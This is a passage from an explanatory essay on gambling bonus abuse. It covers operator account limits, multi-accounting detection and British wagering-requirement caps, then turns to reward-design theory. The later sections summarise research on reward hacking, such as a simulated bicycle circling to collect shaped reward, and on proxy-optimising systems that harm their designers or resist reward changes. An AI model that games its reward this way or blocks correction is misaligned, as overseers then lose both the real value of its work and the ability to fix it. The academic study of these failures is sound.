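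Massachusetts instead requires operators to explain why they limit customers. Its regulator unanimously adopted the rule in February 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that no other state had formally regulated limits. Operators must notify customers within 48 hours of limiting them, notify them again after each further cut, and explain limits imposed before the rule existed. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 238.30 Redline* requires "a specific explanation" and a list of the affected markets.

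The first explanations were often vague. DraftKings told one customer that it had observed activity "indicative of indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". *Bettors In Massachusetts Start Getting Letters On Why They’re Limited* (Edelstein, 2026) found the same repeated words in another customer's letter and concluded that the company was using a template. Fanatics told customers that their behaviour matched "a network of restricted users", according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*. Customers learned the general suspicion but not which bets caused it. Operators have some reason to be vague, because a precise explanation would help innocent customers object but also help bonus hunters avoid suspicion.

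The rule may have a loophole. Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits* reports that several bettors said operators had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice. A spokesperson for the regulator replied that the rule was about limits and did not address closures. The bettors' reports are unconfirmed, but an operator that would rather not explain a limit has a reason to close the account.

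The latest development came in November 2026, when a staff memo alleged that Fanatics had failed to notify 132 customers whom it limited between 29 July and 7 September (Mullan, 2026, *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*). The regulator had not announced a penalty.

### Multi-accounting and its detection

Rhodes, of Britain's gambling regulator, is concerned about whether restrictions push customers towards illegal gambling sites or multi-accounting. He gives no figures for either, but the incentive for multi-accounting is clear. Rewriting an offer reduces its value to everyone, but a restricted customer can still get the full value of an unchanged offer if they can pass as someone else.

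Multi-accounting also weakens controls unrelated to bonuses. If a man bets through his sister's account, the operator checks the wrong person for problem gambling, money laundering and match-fixing. Restricting customers to protect the promotions budget can therefore make the operator's other records less reliable, if those customers start betting through other people's accounts.

Operators first check identity, which can confirm that a real adult holds the account but not who chooses the bets. They can also look for technical signs, such as several accounts on one device or altered software. These signs are ambiguous because families share devices, and operators don't always act on them. According to staff memos that Mullan describes, BetMGM allegedly accepted 190 bets in one day from 25 accounts that it should have blocked because of modified devices or other software problems.

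Network analysis looks for links between accounts. The best measurements come from promotions outside gambling. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform with more than 470 million users, where promotion abuse costs an estimated $10 million a year. In the second half of 2024, the company's user service team reported 315 cases involving 5,373 accounts.

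Some organisers bought subsidised oil, milk and beer to resell at a profit. Meituan limited how much each account could buy, so the organisers recruited ordinary customers to place orders and rewarded them with cash or gifts. In other cases, dealers who earned cashback on sales got friends, relatives or strangers to make repeated purchases. Li and colleagues call all of this fraud, but many participants were real customers using their own accounts, and some did not know the rules. Participants also bought things for themselves, so checking one person's identity or purchases would often find nothing unusual.

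The researchers' system links customers who buy the same product on the same day and also share a detail such as a location or a delivery recipient. A neural network then learns which patterns of links suggest an organised group. Its precision was 93.15%, meaning that about one in 15 of the customers it flagged had done nothing wrong. In use at Meituan, the system prevented between 1.5 and 8.8 times as much financial loss as the methods the researchers compared it with.

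Grab, a ride-hailing company in South-East Asia, faced a more clearly fraudulent scheme in the second half of 2025. Organisers registered thousands of fake passenger accounts and used promotional codes to pay for most or all of each trip. The trips were often fictitious, and colluding drivers collected the money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), a paper by two Grab employees, starts with whether a passenger had used a promotion, which is a very weak clue. Only about 16% of the passengers who had used one were confirmed fraudsters, so blocking everyone who had used one would mostly have hit honest customers.

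Their method groups the trips by driver. If a share p of all trips uses a promotion, and a driver with t trips has a share s, the driver's score is roughly

(s − p) / √(p(1 − p)/t).

Suppose 10% of all trips use a promotion. A driver with 200 trips would normally have about 20 promotional trips. A driver with 24 promotional trips out of 200 scores 0.9, which is unremarkable, but one with 120 scores almost 24. The full method also reduces the scores of drivers with few trips, because their share of promotional trips varies a lot by chance. It then flags the passengers who used promotions with high-scoring drivers.

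On one day near the peak of the attack, a threshold of 10 flagged 3,650 passengers, of whom Grab's reviewers had confirmed 3,322 as fraudsters. Precision rose from 16% to 91%, and the method missed only 15 known fraudsters. Raising the threshold to 40 flagged 126 fewer unconfirmed passengers but missed another 328 confirmed fraudsters. In the earlier example, a precision of 16% would be too low even for withdrawing promotions, while 91% would justify closing an account.

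He and Loh argue that they can publish this method safely. Fake passengers are cheap to create, but each additional driver has to pass identity checks and agree to take part, so spreading the trips over many drivers would cost the organisers too much. They expect the method to work less well where collecting the money is easier. That may limit its use in betting, because a bookmaker pays each customer directly and has no equivalent of the driver.

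Grab had already reduced the attack before the new system went live. In late November its risk team paused some of the promotions, and the number of suspicious passengers began to fall. The company gradually resumed promotions in December and launched the system on 19 December, alongside other new rules. The system then found up to about 300 remaining suspects a day, and the attack never returned to its earlier peak. The pause explains the initial fall, but it also took the promotions away from honest passengers. Better detection may have helped Grab to resume them.

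## Regulators limit the operators' fixes, 2016 to 2026

When a bookmaker restricts a suspected bonus hunter, other customers' offers stay the same. But the conditions on a casino bonus apply to every customer who accepts it, including people who have never heard of bonus hunting. British regulators began to limit those conditions in 2016, first by enforcing consumer law and later by capping wagering requirements.

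### Deposits locked behind wagering

In October 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, opened an investigation into online gambling after the Gambling Commission raised concerns about unfair terms. More than 1,000 players later described their experiences. In one example from the CMA's *Making the online gambling sector fairer* (2018), a player who deposited £20 and received a "free" £20 could have to stake at least £800 before withdrawing any money.

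On slots with a 5% house edge, staking £800 costs £40 on average, which is everything in that player's account. The requirement also applied to the player's own £20, so somebody who doubled their deposit on the first evening and wanted to stop could not withdraw the money.

Operators had a reason to lock the deposit, since this prevents the "second chance" approach, in which a bonus hunter plays with their own money before the bonus. But the lock also stops everyone who changes their mind from withdrawing their deposit.

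The CMA's record of the case, *Online gambling*, lists other obstacles. Some companies made winners take part in publicity, such as posing with an oversized cheque, before they could withdraw. Others set high minimum withdrawals. A customer who deposits £5 at a casino with a £25 minimum has to multiply the money by five to get any of it back, and in a fair game four out of five customers who try will lose it all.

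Six companies gave the CMA formal undertakings. In February 2018 Ladbrokes, William Hill and PT Entertainment agreed that customers could always stop playing and withdraw their own money. BGO made similar commitments in March. In August, Jumpman Gaming and Progress Play agreed to stop limiting how much customers could withdraw and to stop emptying inactive accounts.

The Gambling Commission then required every licensed operator to meet the same standards. In a joint letter closing the case in April 2019, the CMA and the Gambling Commission reported that the industry's dispute service was receiving significantly fewer complaints about bonuses. The drop suggests that the terms were surprising fewer people, but it is weak evidence of whether the bonuses had become worth more.

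### Vague clauses

The CMA also objected to rules against certain styles of play, which operators used to refuse to pay customers their winnings. In November 2017 its project director, George Lusty, said such terms gave operators "a wide degree of discretion" and exposed customers to disproportionate penalties, according to Spotlight Sports Group. CMS Law-Now's *Online companies required to review terms and conditions* (2017) mentions bonus-abuse terms among the regulators' concerns.

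A clause against "irregular play" appeals to operators because, unlike a list of excluded games, it covers exploits nobody has discovered yet. But customers can't tell in advance whether it covers what they are about to do, and the operator can wait for the result before deciding whether it applies.

An operator has little reason to investigate a customer who lost, so in practice the clause falls on winners. Suppose customers each bet £100 at even money in a fair game, and the operator cancels the winnings of one winner in ten, returning only the stake. Half of the customers win, so the average cost is

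0.5 × 0.1 × £100 = £5,

the same as a 5% house edge on a game that appears to have none. The operator makes this money whether or not the winners it picks are hunters.

The undertakings require operators to list every prohibited type or pattern of play and bar them from reserving discretion for themselves, as CMS Law-Now's *CMA agrees undertakings with three online gaming companies* (2018) explains. Operators must also make clear when a customer is playing with restricted money. If they restrict bets made from a customer's own deposit, the game's software must block the forbidden bets automatically.

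Blocking is much kinder to honest customers than confiscation. If the limit is £5 and somebody tries to bet £10, the software rejects the bet and they bet £5 instead. Under the old approach, they might learn about the limit only after winning. Hunters also benefit, because an operator that must list every forbidden method cannot punish one it failed to foresee. The first people to find a new exploit keep their money, and the operator can change the terms only for later customers.

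### Offers that a customer has already begun

Some bookmakers had been reducing or withdrawing free bets after awarding them. The Gambling Commission's *Free bets and account restrictions (in relation to sports betting)* now forbids operators to use account restrictions to do this. If a customer has placed at least one qualifying bet before learning of a restriction, it may not deprive them of the free bet or make the remaining qualifying bets materially harder to place. The guidance gives the example of a stake factor that prevents the customer from placing those bets on the most popular parts of a major football market.

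The rule matters to matched bettors because their profit comes from the free bet at the end. In the earlier £20 example, a bookmaker that cancelled the free bet after the qualifying bet would turn the bettor's £14.54 profit into a 59p loss. The cancellation would do more harm to a fan who had staked £20 without hedging and might not have bet at all if no free bet had been promised.

Operators can still restrict future use of the account, but they can no longer watch how somebody uses an offer and then decide whether to honour it. A new customer has no betting history, so the operator must usually pay out once before it can act. Restricting the account after that limits the loss to about £15 a person at the odds in the example.

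### What customers understood

Clearer terms protect only the people who read and understand them. In December 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that began as a unit of the British government, tested how many people do. It reported the results in *Should wagering requirements on gambling bonus offers be capped?* (2024).

The researchers recruited 4,012 British adults who had gambled in the past year and paid each £1.80 for a simple task. Each person then saw one of four advertisements for an online slot game. All four promised to double the £1.80, but the wagering requirement in the footnote was 1, 5, 10 or 30 times the bonus. People could keep their £1.80, or accept the terms and play with £3.60, in which case their final payment depended on how the game went. In the table, the last three columns cover only those who played.

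| Wagering requirement | Chose to play | Met the requirement | Average final balance | Average time playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 46% | 76% | £2.87 | 2 min 52 s |
| 5 times | 49% | 18% | £2.18 | 3 min 27 s |
| 10 times | 49% | 5% | £2.02 | 3 min 35 s |
| 30 times | 49% | 0.2% | £1.77 | 3 min 30 s |

Players finished with £1.07 more on average than if they had declined the offer under the mildest wagering requirement, and with 3p less under the harshest. The harshest offer still attracted about as many people, as the differences in the first column are within the range of chance. When asked which conditions applied, 62% of participants did not pick out the wagering requirement, although they had just been through a realistic sign-up page.

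This helps explain why operators had used such high multiples. Raising the requirement from 1 to 30 saved £1.10 per player without driving away a detectable number of customers. A bonus hunter would have noticed the change at once, but when only hunters read the terms, an operator can make an offer much worse for everyone and lose little ordinary business.

The team also asked how much a person would have to stake after depositing £20 in an offer that added a £20 bonus. When the wagering requirement was 30 times, 14% answered correctly, compared with 17% at 10 times, 21% at 5 times and 35% at 1 time. About three-quarters guessed too low. People did worse when the requirement applied to the deposit and bonus together, with 12% answering correctly, against 31% when it applied to the bonus alone. Ten times the bonus and five times the combined sum both come to £200, but 22% got the first right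 and 10% the second.

Lucky guesses may partly explain the better score at 1 time. A quarter of the people in the other groups answered £20, which would have been correct at 1 time, so some participants in the 1-time group probably guessed it too. The effect on regret was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, average regret about the decision to play or not was 25.6 at 1 time and 27.9 at 10 times. The sums were tiny and the researchers had provided the money, so a real bonus might provoke stronger feelings.

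The Behavioural Insights Team recommended capping wagering requirements at one times the bonus and banning those that included the deposit. Britain set the cap at 10 times. Torrance, Wright and colleagues, based mainly at Swansea University, then tested an offer that complied with the British cap. Their 2026 paper, *(Mis)Comprehension and (Mistaken) Attractiveness of Financial Gambling Inducements among UK Bettors*, describes showing 585 British gamblers a welcome bonus modelled on a real one, worth 150% of the deposit with a 10-times requirement. Half also saw a worked example explaining that a £50 deposit would bring a £75 bonus and require £750 of betting.

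Of the 291 people who did not see the worked example, 92.4% underestimated the requirement and only 16 got it right. The median answer was £500, ten times the deposit, so it seems that many people understood the multiplier but applied it to the wrong sum. The worked example cut the offer's average attractiveness rating from 3.75 to 2.39 on a six-point scale, though it had less effect on people with more serious gambling problems. The researchers did not test whether the example helped people understand the offer, and participants risked no money.

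Torrance and colleagues call the higher rating "mistaken", and many participants described such offers as economically worthless. But £750 is the total a customer must stake, not the expected cost. On slots with a 5% edge, staking £750 costs £37.50 on average, so a customer who completed the wagering for the £75 bonus would end up £37.50 ahead on average. The worked example corrected one error but may have encouraged another, because readers who mistake £750 for the price will reject an offer with a positive expected value. Stating the expected cost would help more, but the figure would have to vary with the game.

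Jamie Torrance, the study's lead author, told SBC News (2026) that the cap was "a meaningful step in the right direction" but that customers were still badly misjudging what offers required.

### Why the regulator chose ten

In November 2023, the Gambling Commission asked whether it should ban or cap wagering requirements, and it received 74 written responses. Its *Autumn 2023 consultation* (2025) sets out the decision that from 19 January 2026 an operator may not require customers to stake more than ten times the value of a bonus. Some operators had required 60 times. The Commission's *Gambling promotions to be safer and simpler* (2025) gives the example of a £10 bonus with a 50-times requirement, which meant customers had to bet £500, compared with a maximum of £100 under the cap.

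Most of the industry opposed a ban. Companies argued that with no wagering requirement, or one below ten, organised groups would use stolen identities and automated accounts to collect free money on a large scale. Some said this would also increase money laundering. The Gambling Commission replied that nobody had supplied clear evidence for these claims. It had also found nothing to support them in its own casework and intelligence, so it considered the risk low.

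This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most evidence about British bonuses came from a period when operators could set high wagering requirements. It could not show what criminals would do without them. A month after the decision, the Commission used its bulletin on emerging risks to warn of accounts opened with bought identity documents. But it did not connect these accounts to wagering requirements, and it expected operators to catch false identities through identity checks instead.

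Identity checks do nothing about a hunter who uses their own name. The Commission accepted this commercial problem, conceding that operators sometimes need a low requirement to stop people simply taking the bonus and leaving. It gave several reasons for not going below ten:

- If it banned requirements, operators would very probably add other terms to stop customers cashing out, and these might be worse.
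- Customers looking for large bonuses might turn to illegal sites.
- Smaller companies might struggle to compete with rivals that could afford more generous offers.
- There was little evidence that five times would be better than ten.

Operators also warned that they would lose customers because of the changes, but the Gambling Commission noted that they had not shown that people chose an operator solely for its bonuses. One operator reported that three-quarters of its offers already had wagering requirements of ten times the bonus or less.

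The Behavioural Insights Team had doubted that any uniform cap would work, because operators can redesign the games. Two slot machines with the same house edge can give customers very different chances of completing a requirement. For example, a customer with a £10 bonus and a 10-times requirement has to bet £100, which is 1,000 spins at 10p. One machine with a 5% edge pays even money, while another with the same edge returns 100 times the stake about once in 105 spins and otherwise nothing. About 92% of customers still have money at the end on the first machine, compared with about 21% on the second.

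The more volatile machine would disappoint most customers and still cost the operator more. Customers who go broke early stop paying the house edge, so the average amount left from each £10 bonus is about £7.90, compared with £5 on the even-money machine. The few who finish have about £38 each. To reduce the cost of the bonus, the operator would also need to limit what customers could win.

### Banning mixed offers

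The new code also forbids incentives that include more than one type of gambling (betting, casino games, bingo and lotteries). The Commission's reasons were that people who gamble on several products are at greater risk of harm and that mixed offers have confusing terms. Rajania (2025), in *Socially responsible incentives*, lists examples for operators. "Bet £5 and get a £10 free bet" is allowed, but "Bet £5 to get 20 free spins" is not, because it draws a sports bettor into casino games.

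There is an exception for bonus money that customers can spend on any type of product. An operator may therefore offer £10 of credit for a £5 bet, as long as it doesn't steer the customer towards one type. It may still exclude particular games, such as roulette, if it says so clearly.

The rule protects ordinary customers by giving them a choice, but bonus hunters get the same choice, and matched bettors may do better under the exception than they did before. They could not hedge casino spins, and in the earlier example their profit from a £20 offer of that kind was £8.91 or a little more on average. If the operator replaces the spins with credit that works like a free bet, a matched bettor can choose sport, lay the bet on an exchange and make a certain £14.54.

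### The rule against excessive intensity

The Commission's draft also contained a broader rule, which would have required operators to ensure that the design of an incentive "does not lead to excessive intensity of gambling" which might put customers at risk of harm. This rule described the outcome the regulator cared about. The number of times a customer has to stake a bonus is only one possible cause of that outcome.

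The industry objected that nobody could say what "excessive intensity" meant, and the Commission agreed and dropped the clause. It could not find wording that separated harmful incentives from innocuous ones, because whether an offer is acceptable depends on its context and effects. It also did not think that guidance alone would solve the problem.

The draft was meant to replace an older rule that barred rewards from depending on gambling for a set length of time or with a set frequency. Nobody objected to deleting the older rule, so the Commission deleted it anyway. According to Duncalf's *Reminder* (2026), the final code contains requirements that an inspector can check by reading an offer. The multiple must be ten or less, the products must be of one type, and the reward may not grow if the customer finishes early.

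An offer can pass all these checks and still encourage intense gambling. The code sets no minimum time, so a £100 bonus with a 10-times requirement can expire after 24 hours, which obliges the customer to make 1,000 spins at £1 in a day. Like operators trying to pay for lasting customers, the regulator knew what it wanted but could not write it down as a test, so it settled for something it could count.

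### What a capped bonus is worth

The cap makes wagering requirements a much weaker defence against bonus hunters. The table applies the earlier formula for these requirements and game weightings to a £100 bonus, using the example weightings for blackjack and roulette that respondents gave the Commission.

| Game | House edge | Weighting | Turnover at 10 times | Expected cost | Value at 10 times | Value at 30 times |
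|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots | 4% | 100% | £1,000 | £40 | £60 | −£20 |
| Blackjack | 0.5% | 50% | £2,000 | £10 | £90 | £70 |
| Roulette | 2.7% | 30% | £3,333 | £90 | £10 | −£170 |

Only the blackjack player came out ahead with a wagering requirement of 30 times, but all three players do at 10 times. These figures assume that the customer completes the requirement and exclude any house edge paid earlier on the customer's own deposit. A bonus hunter who bets heavily and sometimes goes broke early can do even better, so limits on bet size now matter more to operators than before.

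Wagering requirements alone would remove the profit only if the house edge divided by the weighting were at least 10%. Few slots have an edge that high, but operators could reach 10% by lowering the weightings to 40% for these slots, 27% for roulette and 5% for blackjack. The cap allows this because it applies to the stated multiple. At roulette, a "10-times" requirement already means staking 33 times the bonus.

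If operators cut the weighting of slots to 40%, every slots player would have to stake 25 times the bonus, and the cap would be much less effective. The Commission saw this possibility but decided not to regulate weightings for now. It warned that if operators changed them in ways that considerably affected customers, it could take action and might consult on a complete ban. That threat may restrain operators, but they have to guess how large a change would prompt the Commission to act.

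### What operators changed in 2026

Pavlos Sideris is a director of a marketing company that earns money by referring customers to casinos. A week before the cap took effect, he predicted in *Waging war on wagering* (Sideris, 2026) that deposit bonuses such as "deposit £100, get £100" would disappear unless operators limited the winnings. He thought some companies would just lower their multiples and then have to withdraw the offers within weeks "once the abuse comes pouring in". He expected most to switch to free spins.

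Sideris considered a cap of 20 enough to balance profit with fairness, and the arithmetic partly supports him. At 20 times, a £100 bonus breaks even on slots with a 5% edge but is still worth £20 on slots with a 4% edge. Sideris had an interest in generous advertising budgets, which is a reason for some caution about his predictions that companies would leave Britain.

By November, Business Matters' *From welcome bonuses to daily free spins* (2026) reported that large welcome bonuses with heavy wagering requirements had largely stopped working, and that much of the money was moving from attracting new customers to keeping existing ones, for example through daily free spins. The article gives no figures for the shift.

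Westcombe (2026), in *The UKGC 10x Wagering Cap*, reports that fewer than six British casinos had a permanent welcome offer of free spins with no wagering requirement at the start of the year. By April there were 20, of which 15 had dropped wagering after the cap took effect. The count is rough and comes from the website Westcombe writes for, which ranks such offers. Westcombe's explanation is that some operators found it cheaper to pay winnings in cash than to rebuild their tracking systems around the new limit.

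Small rewards would also explain it. Fifty free spins at 10p with a 5% edge are worth £4.75 on average. A hunter can collect that without staking anything further, but it is far less than the £60 available from a capped £100 bonus on slots with a 4% edge, so a second account is much less tempting. The operator has little to protect and no longer needs a complicated condition, but customers who enjoyed large bonuses lose them.

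Operators have also kept limits on winnings, which the cap does not cover. Westcombe reports that William Hill limits winnings from its free spins to £30, while Betfred and PlayOJO set no limit. How much a limit saves the operator depends on the slot. If a slot pays £100 about once in 1,050 spins and otherwise nothing, 50 free spins are worth £4.75 on average without a limit, but about £1.39 with a £30 limit. Two offers of "50 free spins" can therefore differ in value by more than a factor of three, and a customer would need to know both the limit and the slot's prizes to compare them.

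A tax increase makes it hard to say how much of this the cap caused. On 1 April 2026 the duty on online casino games rose from 21% to 40% of what operators win from customers. From each £100 customers lose, an operator now keeps £60 after the duty instead of £79, so large bonuses would have become harder to afford even without the cap. Westcombe noticed two operators reducing their free spins soon afterwards.

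The government has commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to evaluate the changes, using interviews with operators and surveys that follow gamblers over time. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that the findings would appear later in the year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026).

### Countries that ban or ration bonuses

Other countries have gone further. Torrance and colleagues list Australia, Spain, Belgium and Italy as having prohibited inducements to new customers, though Spain's Supreme Court annulled that part of the country's advertising decree in April 2024. Denmark allows inducements but requires operators to display the essential conditions directly beside the offer.

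Sweden made nearly the opposite choice to Australia. Since 2019, a Swedish licence holder has been allowed to give a customer a bonus only the first time they play there. Hunters can still take the sign-up offer, which they value most, but only once from each operator. The rule also prevents operators from using repeated bonuses to draw people back into gambling.

The Australian approach bans sign-up offers, so operators no longer pay new customers in the hope that they will stay. Operators can still reward existing customers, whose betting they have already seen. Bonus hunters find these rewards harder to get because operators can exclude them. But an operator that chooses recipients by their betting history has the same incentive as DraftKings, whose model favoured the players predicted to lose the most. Britain did not ban welcome bonuses, but its operators are also shifting towards rewards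 for existing customers, if Business Matters is right about where the money is going.

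## What theory says about rewards without loopholes, 1975 to 2025

Britain's Gambling Commission wanted to prevent harmfully intense gambling, could not define it, and capped a number instead. Employers often do something similar, and Steven Kerr, a management scholar, collected examples in a 1975 paper, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for instance, hope professors will teach well but promote them for research. Economists and computer scientists later used mathematics to work out when such a reward does harm and when it is safe.

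### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled workers whose jobs have several parts, not all of them measurable. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

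In their main example, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to work carefully, which is not. The builder is willing to put in a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. A job done with no care is worthless to the homeowner.

If the builder is paid a fixed fee, he divides his hours between speed and care as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends all his hours on speed and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the homeowner can measure the finishing time perfectly.

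This conclusion depends on the two tasks competing for the builder's time. If teaching basic skills also made it easier to teach creative thinking, paying for test scores would make more sense. Strong incentives can also be safe when the worker bears the long-term consequences. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees who neglect their restaurant reduce the value of their own business.

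Employers who can't measure everything can also restrict what workers do, for example by forbidding side jobs during working hours. A fixed fee works only because the builder will do some good work without a bonus, whereas a bonus hunter won't gamble at all without one. In reinforcement learning, a system that earns the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. Operators and AI developers therefore need rewards that vary with behaviour.

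### Extra rewards that cancel out

When a goal is hard to reach, developers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none of it on the way back.

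*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a small numerical example of an exploitable bonus. Four positions in a row lead to a goal worth 100 points, and each step loses 1 point. The designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. With unlimited time, an agent can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

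The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for changes in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes a reward received one step later worth γ times as much. Suppose γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3 points, but a step back now loses an extra 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

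The same thing happens on any path. When γ is 1, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because everything in between cancels. A loop ends where it began, so it earns nothing extra. If every path eventually ends at a point with a potential of zero, the extra rewards change the total for every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The best policy therefore stays the best. With γ below 1, the terms cancel in the same way once the later rewards are discounted.

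Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for several common learning algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting the system with Φ as its first guess of each situation's value. It therefore changes where learning starts but not the system's goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that on a humanoid robot, potential-based rewards barely sped up learning compared with ordinary shaping, though the results depended much less on the size of the shaping rewards.

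Turnover-based promotions reward customers for betting in loops. Equal bets on red and black, for example, usually leave a customer's balance unchanged but add to their turnover, and nothing later subtracts that turnover.

An operator can't simply copy the solution, because an extra reward that cancels out gives nobody a reason to sign up. The sticky bonus comes closest to it, since it cancels out for customers who withdraw money but not for those who lose everything. The earlier formula for the bonus's value in a fair game, B(1 − (D + B)/T), equals B times the chance of going broke.

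Even a small reward for progress can do harm if it doesn't cancel out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can collect a large reward M at its goal but must then wait a long time before trying again. The system also receives M/20 for every step it spends at an intermediate stage. If M is 100 and each trip to the goal and back takes 50 steps, going for the goal earns about 2 points a step, while staying at the intermediate stage earns 5.

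Potential-based shaping prevents this problem, but if the original reward has a loophole, the best policy will still exploit it.

### Rewards that never conflict

Skalse and colleagues asked when the original reward can be safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count as a conflict.

A pair of reward functions is obviously unhackable in two cases. The first is when they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. The second is when one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score, so it can't contradict the other but offers no guidance either. The interesting case would be a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but still useful.

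Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, the pair of reward functions is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot must either clean or skip each room with certainty. The unrewarded kitchen is worth only 1 point, so it can never outweigh a difference in how many of the other two rooms are cleaned.

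The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy score (attic and bedroom) | True value (all rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the attic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second is worth almost twice as much to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may use any stochastic policy, meaning that it can choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable pairs are the equivalent and trivial ones.

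The argument is easiest to follow for a system that can pick a policy at random and then follow it throughout. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. The system can mix them by picking the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Under each reward, any other policy is exactly as good as some mixture of these two. If a policy is as good as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, and one with a 70% chance under the proxy, then a 65% mixture is better than that policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The rewards avoid this only if the two percentages match for every policy, which makes them equivalent.

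The theorem holds even if the system considers only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

The result changes if the system chooses from a finite number of policies. Provided those policies differ in what they do, every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The robot that must either clean or skip each room, with no randomness, has eight possible plans, and a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is such a proxy.

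This gives designers a reason to restrict behaviour, but a restriction doesn't make every proxy safe. Rewarding the robot for the attic alone is hackable even with only eight plans. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also be unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, the owner can safely count each as 1. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning both other rooms, and counting rooms ranks them the other way round. A maximum bet similarly restricts bonus hunters, but whether the offer is then safe depends on its other terms.

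### Leaving out something valuable

The theorem on hackable pairs shows that rewards can conflict, but not how much damage this can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied the damage in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), for rewards that leave out something people value.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so they reward the system only for revenue and engagement. The four goals compete for limited space and attention, so the model requires the squares of their values to add up to no more than 100.

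Suppose none of the four can fall below zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part-way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, both the reward and the true value rise. After the halfway point, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, and the system ends up worse than when it started. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the reward was working well.

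Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under three conditions, a system makes its designers worse off without limit, whichever things they chose to include in its reward. The system must keep optimising as far as it can. Changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each additional unit of something is worth less than the last or takes more resources to produce. Finally, at least one of the things left out of the reward must be able to fall far enough.

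In the table, the floor at zero prevents this. A capped bonus does much the same for an operator, because a hunter with one account can't take more than the cap. Don Johnson's loss rebates had much higher limits, so casinos had far more to lose.

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the reward leaves out, so that any increase in the reward is a real improvement. But this is hard to do reliably, because the designers would have to protect a long list of things they hadn't thought to mention.

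The other remedy is for the designers to review the current state at regular intervals and choose a new reward based on whatever would now add the most value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, a little more revenue or engagement adds seven times as much value per unit as a little more diversity or well-being. At the halfway stage, all four add the same value per unit. Designers who review the system at that point can stop it and keep a value of 20.

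Improvement is guaranteed only if the designers know what matters most at each review, and the system neither makes large changes between reviews nor prevents the designers from changing its reward. The system must also avoid waste, reducing diversity only when this increases revenue or engagement. If it might be wasteful, the designers can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

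Gambling operators also corrected their offers repeatedly, but rarely met these assumptions. A bookmaker can't see the bets that customers place on an exchange, so it may not know what it is paying for. Many bonus hunters can also take a profitable offer before the operator next reviews it.

### Blocking one exploit at a time

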